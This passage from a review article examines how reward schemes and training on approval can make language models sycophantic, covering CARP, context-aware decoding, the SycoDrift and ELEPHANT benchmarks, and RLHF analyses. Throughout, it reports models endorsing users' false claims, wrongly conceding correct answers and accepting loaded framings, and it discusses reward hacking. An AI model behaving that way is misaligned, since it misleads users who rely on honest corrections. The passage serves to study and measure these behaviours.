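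To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 good answers, making about half of them longer and the other half more sycophantic. The decoder scored the original as the better match to its prompt 87.7% of the time. That figure combines both kinds of rewrite, but even if the decoder scored the original higher than every longer rewrite, it must have done the same for at least about 75% of the sycophantic ones.

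However, the rewrites tested flattery rather than agreement. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to keep the facts, stance and conclusions the same, so no rewrite was supposed to agree with a claim that the original had rejected. The instructions suggested adding compliments and polite openings. In one example, a plain answer to whether tacos are Mexican became a gushing one that began with "Absolutely!" and called them a "delightful dish".

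A reward for dependence on the prompt can discourage flattery while encouraging agreement. Compliments fit any prompt, so they don help the decoder infer which one was given, and they dilute the features that do. Agreement such as "Yes, it's the kneading" can help it infer both the question and the user's opinion.

The theory behind CARP has the same limit. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the decoder largely ignores artifacts, their term for features of a response that don't depend on the prompt. Flattery roughly fits that description, but agreement doesn't, because the opinion the model agrees with comes from the prompt. Having four responses per prompt helps cancel out quirks that differ between them, but if all four leaned towards the user's opinion, the decoder could learn that shared lean as part of what the user wanted.

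### What a recoverable prompt doesn't guarantee

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could tell the answers people preferred from the ones they rejected. It was right 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers see this as a sign that their score captures something human labels don't, but it also means the score alone is a poor guide to which answer is better. Even on maths problems, it picked the right answer only 47% of the time.

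Combining the score with human preferences improved the larger reward model, which has nine billion parameters. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. It also more often preferred an answer that stayed on topic to an equally polished one that drifted (64.2%, up from 50.0%).

Safety was one of the areas where accuracy fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for one with two billion parameters. The right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which the decoder treats as off-topic. "I can't help with that" also fits many requests, so it has the same weakness as "I don't know".

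The researchers obtained those figures with a safeguard that switched off the adjustment for any pair in which the preferred response's error was much higher than the other's. When they set the cutoff so loosely that the safeguard could hardly ever have applied, the smaller model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.7%.

This is the closest CARP comes to testing how a reward for revealing the prompt scores a response that resists the user. The test still differs considerably from the worked example, because a correction can discuss the user's claim in detail, whereas a refusal often avoids the subject. A reward model trained this way might score a blunt refusal lower than a well-explained correction.

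Lu and colleagues also warn that their score may reward answers that are on topic but false. "Yes, kneading by hand makes sourdough dense" would be such an answer. The researchers rely mainly on the human preference data to keep answers accurate.

### Amplifying the context during generation

Developers can use almost the same ratio without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted language models to give more weight to documents in their prompts. In their example, LLaMA's prompt includes a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", which was true when its training data ended.

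Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, with the document c and without it. It then chooses the next word w with a probability proportional to

p(w|x, c) · [ p(w|x, c) / p(w|x) ]^α

where both probabilities also take account of the words the model has already written. This has the same form as the best policy in the sourdough example, with α in place of 1/β. The differences are that it works one word at a time and that its baseline is the model without any document, not an average over documents. As in the sourdough example, a context that doesn't change the model's predictions has no effect, however large α is.

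Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on documents that contradict what the model learned in training. One test, NQ-Swap, uses documents in which researchers have replaced the answer to a question with a random name or other entity. The model passes if it gives the replacement as its answer. With α = 1, the method raised the pass rate of the largest LLaMA they tested from 9.6% to 37.7%.

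Rewarding a model for following its prompt over its own knowledge makes sense when a document is more up to date than the model. But the replacement answers in NQ-Swap are false, so a model passes by repeating a false claim from its prompt against its own knowledge. If the claim had come from the user, a test of sycophancy would count the same behaviour as a failure. Shi and colleagues describe their aim as overriding the model's knowledge with reliable information, but their formula doesn't measure reliability.

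*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) tested context-aware decoding on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On FaithEval, where a passage supports a false answer, the share of responses that followed the passage rose from 63.6% to 73.7%. On ordinary, accurate passages, the average score fell by 2.1 points, and the method made 7.1% of otherwise correct answers wrong. Doubling the strength of the adjustment increased the drop in score to 7.7 points.

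Lee and colleagues point out that the usual baseline removes both the passage and the instruction to answer from it. They compared it with baselines that change only one of these, and with their own method, which uses two baselines and sets a separate strength for each. The table shows the change in average score compared with ordinary sampling.

| What the baseline changes | Passages with false answers | Ordinary passages |
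|---|---|---|
| Removes the passage and its instruction (context-aware decoding) | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| Swaps in an unrelated passage | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Reverses the instruction | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Changes each separately (Lee and colleagues' method) | +7.2 | +0.8 |

What the method amplifies depends on what differs between the two sides of the comparison, as with MIPO's rejected responses. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the models' answers about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did, so a baseline that changes both mostly amplifies the passage's influence. Similarly, comparing against a random prompt changes both the topic and the opinion, but mostly teaches the model to respond to the topic.

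Reversing the instruction alone still had a large effect, shifting the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one by 1.4 to 8.4, depending on the model. Similarly, a user's opinion might have little effect on most of the words in a reply about bread but still determine whether the reply attributes the problem to the kneading.

### When the answer was already right

Context-aware decoding can also spoil a correct answer that the passage confirms. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died. The model already had the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and the passage gave it too. With context-aware decoding, the model answered "Richard Harris", the first actor.

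This may be because the method gives no boost to a word that is equally likely in both runs, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such techniques, notes. The model was already confident about Gambon, so the passage could hardly make that name more likely. But the passage also mentioned the first actor's death, which could have made Harris more likely. The ratio measures how much the context changes a prediction, so it gives little credit to a correct answer that was already likely without the context. For the same reason, a correction that the model would have given to anyone gets no credit in the sourdough example.

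Tao and Agrawal's remedy is to ignore the passage if the model makes nearly the same prediction with and without it and is confident without it. Otherwise, their method uses the passage and amplifies its influence only when the model is unsure. Adding these checks to context-aware decoding improved accuracy by 26 to 42 percentage points on questions designed to separate useful passages from useless ones.

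The checks help much less when a misleading passage changes the model's answer. On 100 questions with passages that contained a plausible wrong answer, an eight-billion-parameter Llama was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the new method. A large change in the model's prediction doesn't show whether the passage is informative or misleading. A user's confident but mistaken opinion would raise the same problem.

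### From documents to users

Researchers have also applied the formula to information about the user. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) uses personal, demographic and cultural details as the context, and lets developers turn their influence up or down. *SteerX* (2025), a paper on personalisation, uses the same method with the user's history as the context.

Suppose that history includes the belief about kneading, and that without the history the model affirms the belief 20% of the time, corrects it 60% and hedges 20%. With the history, it affirms the belief 50% of the time and corrects it 30%, as in the worked example. If the first word of the reply settles which answer the model gives, setting the strength to 1 raises affirmations to 78% and cuts corrections to 9%. Setting it to −1 cancels the history's influence and returns the model to 20% affirmations and 60% corrections.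 The same ratio can thus increase or reduce deference, but either setting also changes how much the model uses everything else in the history, such as the user having only a small oven.

Shapira and colleagues found that following documents and deferring to users go together, so results such as those on NQ-Swap may be relevant to sycophancy. They measured how often a model changed its answer when the user backed a different one, and how often it did so when the backing came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time for the user and 27% for the source, while Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78% and 98% of the time. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was right, so Opus 5 also rejected many good corrections from users.

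The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to make models less sycophantic. Instructions that mentioned only the user also made the models less willing to follow trustworthy sources, and the two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. The researchers only tested changes that reduced the models' responsiveness to context. If the link also holds in the other direction, a reward that makes a model more responsive to its context would also make it defer more to its users.

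## How far do models bend towards what the prompt reveals about the user?

The chatbot in the sourdough example endorsed a false theory more often when the user believed it than when the user rejected it. The figures were made up, but researchers can measure the same kind of gap in real models by asking the same question twice and changing only what the prompt reveals about the user.

### Asking the same question twice

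The change to the prompt may be an added opinion ("I think it's the kneading"), a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"), or background such as a user profile or an earlier conversation. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) used opinions and challenges to test five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, even though the users said they weren't sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged a correct answer. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the attribution, although each could name the right poet if asked.

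A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a single changed answer proves little, and a difference in averages over hundreds of prompts is much better evidence. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent each of their prompts to four chatbot apps three times. An automated judge looked for three kinds of sycophancy in the responses and gave the same verdict all three times in only 76% of cases.

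Even a reliable average can mislead if it counts agreement with right and wrong users alike. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are right. One model agrees with all of those users and with 20% of the users who are wrong, while another agrees with 60% of both groups. Both agree 60% of the time overall, but the second endorses three times as many errors and rejects 40% of the correct claims. The overall rate also depends on how many users are right. If 80% were, the first model would agree 84% of the time without being any more sycophantic. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) found a similar problem with tests that challenge a model's answers, because a model that is willing to change its answer doesn't necessarily do so only when it should.

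### Grading whether the agreement was warranted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader that considers whether the user was right. It first needs a label for the user's claim, which can be valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. Unverifiable claims include personal reports such as "My boss yelled at me today", which a chatbot can usually accept, and beliefs that would worry a mental health professional, such as that large groups are conspiring against the user. The grader treats these two kinds of claim differently.

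Next, a language model sorts the response into one of seven types, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules then combine the two labels. Failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as the opposite error.

The grader can therefore catch unstated agreement. In one of the researchers' examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The response describes various theories and calls the science "complex and still debated". It counts as sycophantic because it treats a settled question as open, even though it never says that the user is right.

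Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered sycophantic, but also 24 that the majority considered acceptable. On another 99 examples, it matched the label agreed by five experts on 92. These are good results, though the three researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their labels, which probably made the task look more clear-cut than it is.

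The grader's absolute rates are probably too high, since its errors in the larger test were all in that direction. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable because the same grader scores both sides. However, the grader's input also includes the conversation, so a user's profile could affect how it scores a borderline response.

### The SycoDrift experiment

The test messages come from the SycoDrift dataset. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 3,298 of them, each meant to get a chatbot to endorse a doubtful claim by making disagreement seem rude or harmful. The senders are 953 invented people from a public collection of personas, and each message exploits something about its sender. For example, one person might treat expertise in one field as authority in another, or expect so much warmth that any correction would seem cold. The claims concern facts, moral conflicts, the users' beliefs about themselves,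 their work and plans, and the nature of AI.

Fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta responded to the messages under 13 conditions. In the baseline condition, the model saw only the message. In the others, it also saw a one-paragraph profile of the user, an earlier conversation of more than 20,000 words, or both. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of inappropriate agreement changed from the baseline.

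| Earlier conversation | No profile | Sender's profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | +7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| The sender's own chats | +1.7 | +3.5 |
| A different person's chats | +2.2 | +5.0 |

Placing the sender's profile directly before the message caused the largest increase, raising the average rate by 6.97 points, from roughly 22% to 29%. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

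A profile of someone else changed the rate by 0.35 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. That person was chosen to differ as much as possible from the sender in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The increase therefore can't come merely from having a profile or a long prompt.

Inappropriate agreement was 6.6 points more common with the sender's profile than with someone else's, nearly as large a gap as between the sender's profile and no profile. This matters for MIPO, where rejected responses written with a random user's profile looked less likely to cause sycophancy than ones written with no profile. On messages like these, using random profiles would remove hardly any of the difference in inappropriate agreement between the chosen and rejected responses.

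The experiment doesn't show why the sender's profile has this effect. The profile may make the claim more credible. A message that relies on the sender's medical training is more persuasive if the profile confirms that training, and it would then be reasonable to give the claim a little more weight, though not to endorse it. A stated wish for agreement seems to explain little of the effect. The profile raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 58%, and in a follow-up analysis its effect was only slightly stronger for people whose descriptions suggested that they liked to be agreed with.

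Chats about personal matters raised the rate even when they belonged to somebody else. They still raised it, by 2.4 points, when they made up only a tenth of the earlier conversation and technical questions filled the rest. A long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect. The profile raised the rate by 7.0 points when it came directly before the message, by 3.9 when the technical conversation came in between, and by 1.8 when the sender's own chats did.

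The tone of the message seems to matter as well. Without any profile or conversation, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. The two sets of messages were different, so tone may not account for the whole gap. The profile's effect was about the same whether the claim could do serious harm (6.99 points) or moderate harm (6.94 points).

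The yes-or-no rates also don't capture all of the movement. Models that rarely agreed inappropriately, including one with a baseline rate of only 0.18%, had little room to show an effect. On the scale from 0 to 6, however, every model moved towards agreement when it saw the sender's profile, by 0.47 on average. For instance, a model might go from softly challenging a claim to responding neutrally, which still wouldn't count as inappropriate agreement. A dependence reward could amplify slight shifts like this.

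Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect their figures to overstate what happens in ordinary use. Invented people have clearer and more consistent preferences than real ones, and the researchers designed each message to fit its sender's profile. A real chatbot's memory of a user is patchier, and most questions have nothing to do with it. They also switched off the extended reasoning that many of these models offer, so the results don't show whether thinking for longer would reduce the effect. And because the models answered only one message each time, the experiment didn't test what happens when a user keeps pushing.

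(Gemini 3.1 Pro served as the grader and was also one of the 14 models. It flagged its own responses slightly more often than the other models' on average, so there is no sign that it went easy on itself.)

### Agreement and mirroring in real conversations

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American students, who spent two weeks using a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from statistics homework to dinner. The researchers then gave these conversation histories to several models and measured agreement and mirroring separately.

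To measure agreement, they took ten personal conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all ten. ChatGPT rewrote the stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

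The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context, and the estimated change, in percentage points, when it had a student's full history or a memory profile distilled from that history.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
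| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, perhaps partly because the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the response. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the 14 models in the SycoDrift experiment, where no model's rate rose by more than 21.4 points when it saw the sender's profile. Its increase here was more than twice as large. The instruction to personalise may help explain the difference, although the questions and graders also differed.

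These estimates are less certain than the table suggests. In the researchers' regression, the main estimate describes participants who were neither men nor liberals, only eight of the 38, and separate terms adjust it for everyone else. None of those terms was statistically significant, so the averages may be similar, but a sample this small could easily miss a difference. The Llama figures also leave out 38% of the students' histories because the model responded to them with gibberish.

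Conversations unrelated to the student also affected sycophancy. When Jain and colleagues filled the prompt with ChatGPT-generated exchanges about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. But in the SycoDrift experiment, unrelated technical conversation slightly lowered the rate. The kind of conversation may matter, since helping someone with their writing gives a model more chances to encourage them than solving equations does, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

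In the mirroring test, the models explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, including abortion, taxes and immigration. Each participant saw two explanations per subject, one written with their history and one without, and rated how closely each reflected their own political views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). The test covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini because it required the participants' time.

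Having the history made no significant difference on average (+0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT), but the result depended on whether the model could work out the person's politics. Each model also wrote a guess at the participant's views, which the participant rated for accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 for no guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with explanations that were 0.20 points closer to the participant's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was associated with a shift of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 points for GPT.

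That shift is modest, and part of it may come from some people giving high marks to everything, since the same people rated both the guesses and the explanations. The published equation doesn't account for whether people who rated the guesses highly also gave higher ratings to the explanations written without their history.

Agreement could thus rise after conversations that revealed nothing about the student, while mirroring rose only when the history revealed the student's politics. A reward that compares responses to different users would therefore favour mirroring, because it differs between users, but not a rise in agreement that any conversation causes.

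### Accepting the user's side of the story

People more often describe a situation in a way that takes a belief for granted than state the belief and ask a chatbot to confirm it. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test for such cases around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. They call a model socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much. A model can do this by validating the user's feelings, giving vague advice instead of clear guidance, accepting a questionable framing, or taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

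Of these, framing is the closest to the baker's problem. One user in their data wrote, "I feel like I have a psycho girlfriend lol." GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels and asked what had been happening. Another model replied that relationships often have challenges and that the user might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors from your girlfriend". That reply doesn't repeat the insult, but it still treats the girlfriend as the problem.

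On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the 11 models accepted the user's framing 88% of the time on average, compared with 60% for people who answered the same requests. The 88% would be hard to interpret without the human figure, because most requests for advice contain nothing that needs challenging. The gaps were wider on the other two measures. Models validated the user in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people, and avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21% for people.

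Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models accepted the poster's framing at a rate 34 points higher than the top-voted human comments did. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, at 21 points below the human rate. In response to nearly 3,800 other messages that contained a loaded assumption, such as "I still believe he was my soulmate", the models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time.

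All of these figures depend on GPT-4o as the judge, and it may be a poor judge of framing. Cheng and colleagues found that it matched human experts at least 83% of the time on every measure. But Klem and Peters used the same judge with the same instructions and found less agreement. On the 83 responses where two annotators agreed with each other, the annotators judged that 30% accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o judged that 52% did. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on only 64% of these responses. The true rates may therefore be well below 88%. The gap between models and people would remain if GPT-4o makes the same mistakes on both, but it may not, because chatbots write very differently from Reddit commenters.

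For the test of moral conflicts, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The models had to answer only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for "you're the asshole" and "not the asshole", so the test needed no judge. On average, the 11 models told both parties they weren't to blame in 48% of the disputes, with rates from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini to 68% for the smallest Llama.

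Some of that may be a reasonable response to different accounts. In one dispute, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner first. In the mother's version, she went for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The rewriting added an excuse that wasn't in the original, and a careful reader who saw only her version might also decide she wasn't at fault. But users don't give a chatbot the other side's version either, so a model that always accepts the user's version will often be wrong.

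A dependence reward gives a model no incentive to tell everyone "not the asshole", or to offer stock validation such as "it's understandable that you feel that way", because these responses, like generic flattery, fit almost any prompt. It could encourage the model to take the user's side in detail, for example by agreeing with a teenager that their mother should have made dinner before going out, because only the teenager's version of the story would prompt that response.

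### Different tests, different rankings

A model that does well on one test of sycophancy may do badly on another. SycEval, a 2025 test that mainly looks for explicit agreement on factual questions, rated Gemini more sycophantic than GPT-4o, while ELEPHANT found the reverse. GPT-5 was one of the better models on ordinary requests for advice but accepted about 95% of the loaded assumptions, more than any other model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the kinds of sycophancy aren't straightforwardly correlated. A developer would therefore have to measure several kinds separately to find out whether a dependence reward had made a model sycophantic.

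How people reach a model also matters. Most researchers send prompts through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model. Most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add instructions or other features that the user never sees. In spring 2026, Klem and Peters used both routes to give four models 1,000 posts from ELEPHANT in which the forum had blamed the poster, and 1,000 of its paired disputes.

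| Model | Accepts framing, API | Accepts framing, app | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 62.8% | 92.7% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 59.9% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 58.9% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 63.1% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The apps of the three American companies cleared both sides roughly twice as often as the same models did through the API, while DeepSeek's app did so about half as often. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't test this because they couldn't see the instructions. For DeepSeek, they suggest that Chinese culture's emphasis on harmony may favour consistent verdicts. That explanation seems weak, since another version of DeepSeek had the highest rate in the study.

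Most studies use the API, and the results for the three American companies suggest that these studies understate the sycophancy ordinary users encounter, whatever the cause. Unlike the framing columns, the columns on clearing both sides don't rely on GPT-4o's doubtful judgement.

Newer models aren't clearly better on this test. Through the API, GPT-5 cleared both sides in 22% of disputes and ChatGPT-5.3 in 20%. The rate fell from 15% to 11% between Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 15% to 22% between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6, and from 65% to 82% between DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash. These comparisons are rough, because the later study used only some of the disputes and the models aren't always direct successors. They also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting their data. The even newer Claude Opus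 5 and Sonnet 5 also switched answers to suit the user in Shapira and colleagues' tests.

### From a measured lean to a trained one

The SycoDrift results come closest to measuring the gap in the sourdough example, because they compare responses to the same message with and without information about its sender. On average, models agreed inappropriately 22% of the time without the sender's profile and 29% of the time with it. Suppose developers took a model with exactly these rates and rewarded it for making its responses depend on the profile. With β = 1, and with all agreeing responses treated as one response and all others as another, the formula from the sourdough example would raise the 29% to about 37%.

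No experiment has yet tested that calculation. All of these studies examined finished models, which their developers had trained in several ways at once, and none varied a reward for dependence on the prompt to see how agreement changed. The lean towards the user that they measured could have come from something else, such as training on what people approve of.

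## Do rewards for approval explain sycophancy better?

Rewards for approval probably explain most of the sycophancy measured so far better than rewards for depending on the prompt do. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose developers trained on human approval, while rewards for depending on the prompt have mostly been limited to research papers. If people like a chatbot to agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group sycophancy with long-windedness and excessive politeness as surface features that win approval without improving an answer. They add that using a language model in place of human raters introduces its own biases.

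Whether approval training increases agreement depends on what the raters prefer and how the model behaved before the training. The mathematics behind this applies equally to a reward for depending on the prompt.

### When a reward raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider users who believe something false. The reference model agrees with some of them and corrects others. (This is a different team from the one that compared deference to users with deference to trustworthy sources.) They prove that the best policy under a KL penalty changes the share of agreeing responses by

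Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

A is 1 if a response agrees and 0 otherwise, r is the reward, and β is the penalty's strength (the paper uses β for its reciprocal). The covariance and the average are both over the reference model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for the others.

If β is large, so that training is gentle, the change is approximately

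p(1 − p) · (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for not agreeing) / β

where p is the share of responses that agreed before training. The difference in brackets is the mean gap, and its sign determines whether agreement rises or falls.

The gap comes from the raters. A reward model usually computes the probability that people prefer one response to another as σ of the difference between the two rewards. Suppose that raters who compare an agreeing response with a correction choose the agreeing one 62% of the time. With enough data, the reward model scores agreement higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If the reference model agrees with 30% of the mistaken users, training raises that to 41% with β = 1 and to 53% with β = 0.5. These numbers are made up, but they show how a mild preference among raters can make the model agree much more often.

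The factor p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so the reward has little effect there. If the reference model agreed with only 1% of mistaken users, the same reward with β = 1 would raise that to 1.6%.

Stronger training can reverse a reward's effect on agreement. In a case adapted from the paper, every agreeing response scores 1, nine-tenths of corrections score 0, and the remaining tenth are excellent and score 5. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.5. If the reference model agrees half the time, weaker training with β = 5 raises agreement slightly, to 51%, but stronger training with β = 1 cuts it to 15%, because the policy concentrates on the few excellent corrections. Similarly, if a reward favours correction on average but gives a few agreeing responses very high scores, strong training could increase agreement.

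For a similar reason, the gap may not be positive even if raters usually prefer agreement. The gap equals the average log-odds of their choices, so a few agreeing responses that almost every rater rejects can outweigh many that a slim majority prefers.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Rewards for approval don't explain sycophancy better on most of the questions Shapira and colleagues tested. They took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each question, they told a model to support the user in 64 responses and correct the user in another 64. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the larger reward models were no better than the smallest.

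That figure may overstate the preference for agreement. The instructions for the agreeing responses also encouraged a supportive manner, and the researchers concede that the reward models may have given higher scores for that style. They didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the agreement may also have been harmless. In one form of prompt the paper lists, the user suggests the correct answer, and one of the paper's examples is "What is your favorite color? I think the answer is Blue".

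The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how selection affects sycophancy. They drew varying numbers of responses from an eight-billion-parameter Llama and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Drawing more responses made the selected one more sycophantic on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This isn't surprising, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the responses. But a different model had written the responses used to measure the gap, which shows that the preference wasn't specific to one model's responses. A version of the Llama trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

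Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim:

λ = β · ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the rest. In the example with 62% of raters, λ is 0.49, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that no other policy that avoids the increase stays closer to the ordinary trained one. But the penalty only prevents a rise, so the original 30% remains. It also needs something that can tell which claims are false and which responses agree with them, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers haven't tested the correction themselves.

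### The same condition with PMI as the reward

The theorem doesn't require the reward to come from people, so the reward can be PMI. In the sourdough example, the mean gap for believers is 0.82, so agreement rises. The exact formula gives the same increase as the direct calculation.

The theorem also helps to show where a PMI gap comes from. For the replies to a prompt x that take a particular stance a, such as affirming the theory, the average PMI is

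log [p(a|x) / p(a)] + KL( p(y|x, a) ‖ p(y|a) )

The logarithm measures how much more often the model takes that stance after this prompt than on average. The KL term measures how specific the wording of those replies is to this prompt. The reward for corrections has the same two parts. Under gentle training, a PMI reward therefore favours agreement over correction when the model's stance leans towards the user's, unless its corrections are specific enough to this user to offset that.

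Unlike a PMI reward, a reward for approval depends on what raters like, regardless of what the model did before. Raters can push a model towards affirming the theory even if it initially treats everyone alike, when a PMI reward would have no difference to amplify. They can also reward generic flattery, or mark down a detailed correction they didn't want to read.

### What people choose

To find out what raters prefer, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between two models' responses. In Community Alignment, which Nam and colleagues also used, people chose among four responses, which the researchers split into pairs.

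The table shows, in percentage points, how often the more agreeable response was preferred minus how often the less agreeable one was.

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
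| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small partly because the two responses were equally agreeable in 40% of the HH-RLHF pairs, 52% of the Arena pairs and 70% of the Community Alignment pairs. Many of the positive margins come from valid claims, where the agreeable response was often the right one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

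The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is a serious exception because it's the largest in the table and comes from cases where the user needed correcting. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as Arena voters do. Such a rater may share the prompt's misconception and choose agreement because it looks correct. But the Arena and HH-RLHF margins are almost the same on contested claims about the nature of AI (12.1 and 11.1), and the collections differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the conjecture is right.

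A small margin can still have a noticeable effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If those odds became a reward gap for agreeing with mistaken users, training with β = 1 would raise a model's agreement from 30% to about 38% on either of the first two datasets, and to 32% on Community Alignment. These estimates are rough because the odds cover both valid and invalid claims. But a reward model trained on the same data might not separate them either. If most of the agreement in the data is justified, the model may learn to reward agreement in general. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it by training models on the choices.

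The margins also depend on the grader. Two other language models gave positive margins on all three collections, but any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, if either, in only 54 to 61% of response pairs.

### When a judge does the rating

Developers increasingly replace the raters with a language model that scores responses against written criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can reward agreement by accident. They selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, from a list of values that AI models express in real conversations. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite, from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The researchers then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on each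 rubric for 1,000 steps, with another model scoring the responses.

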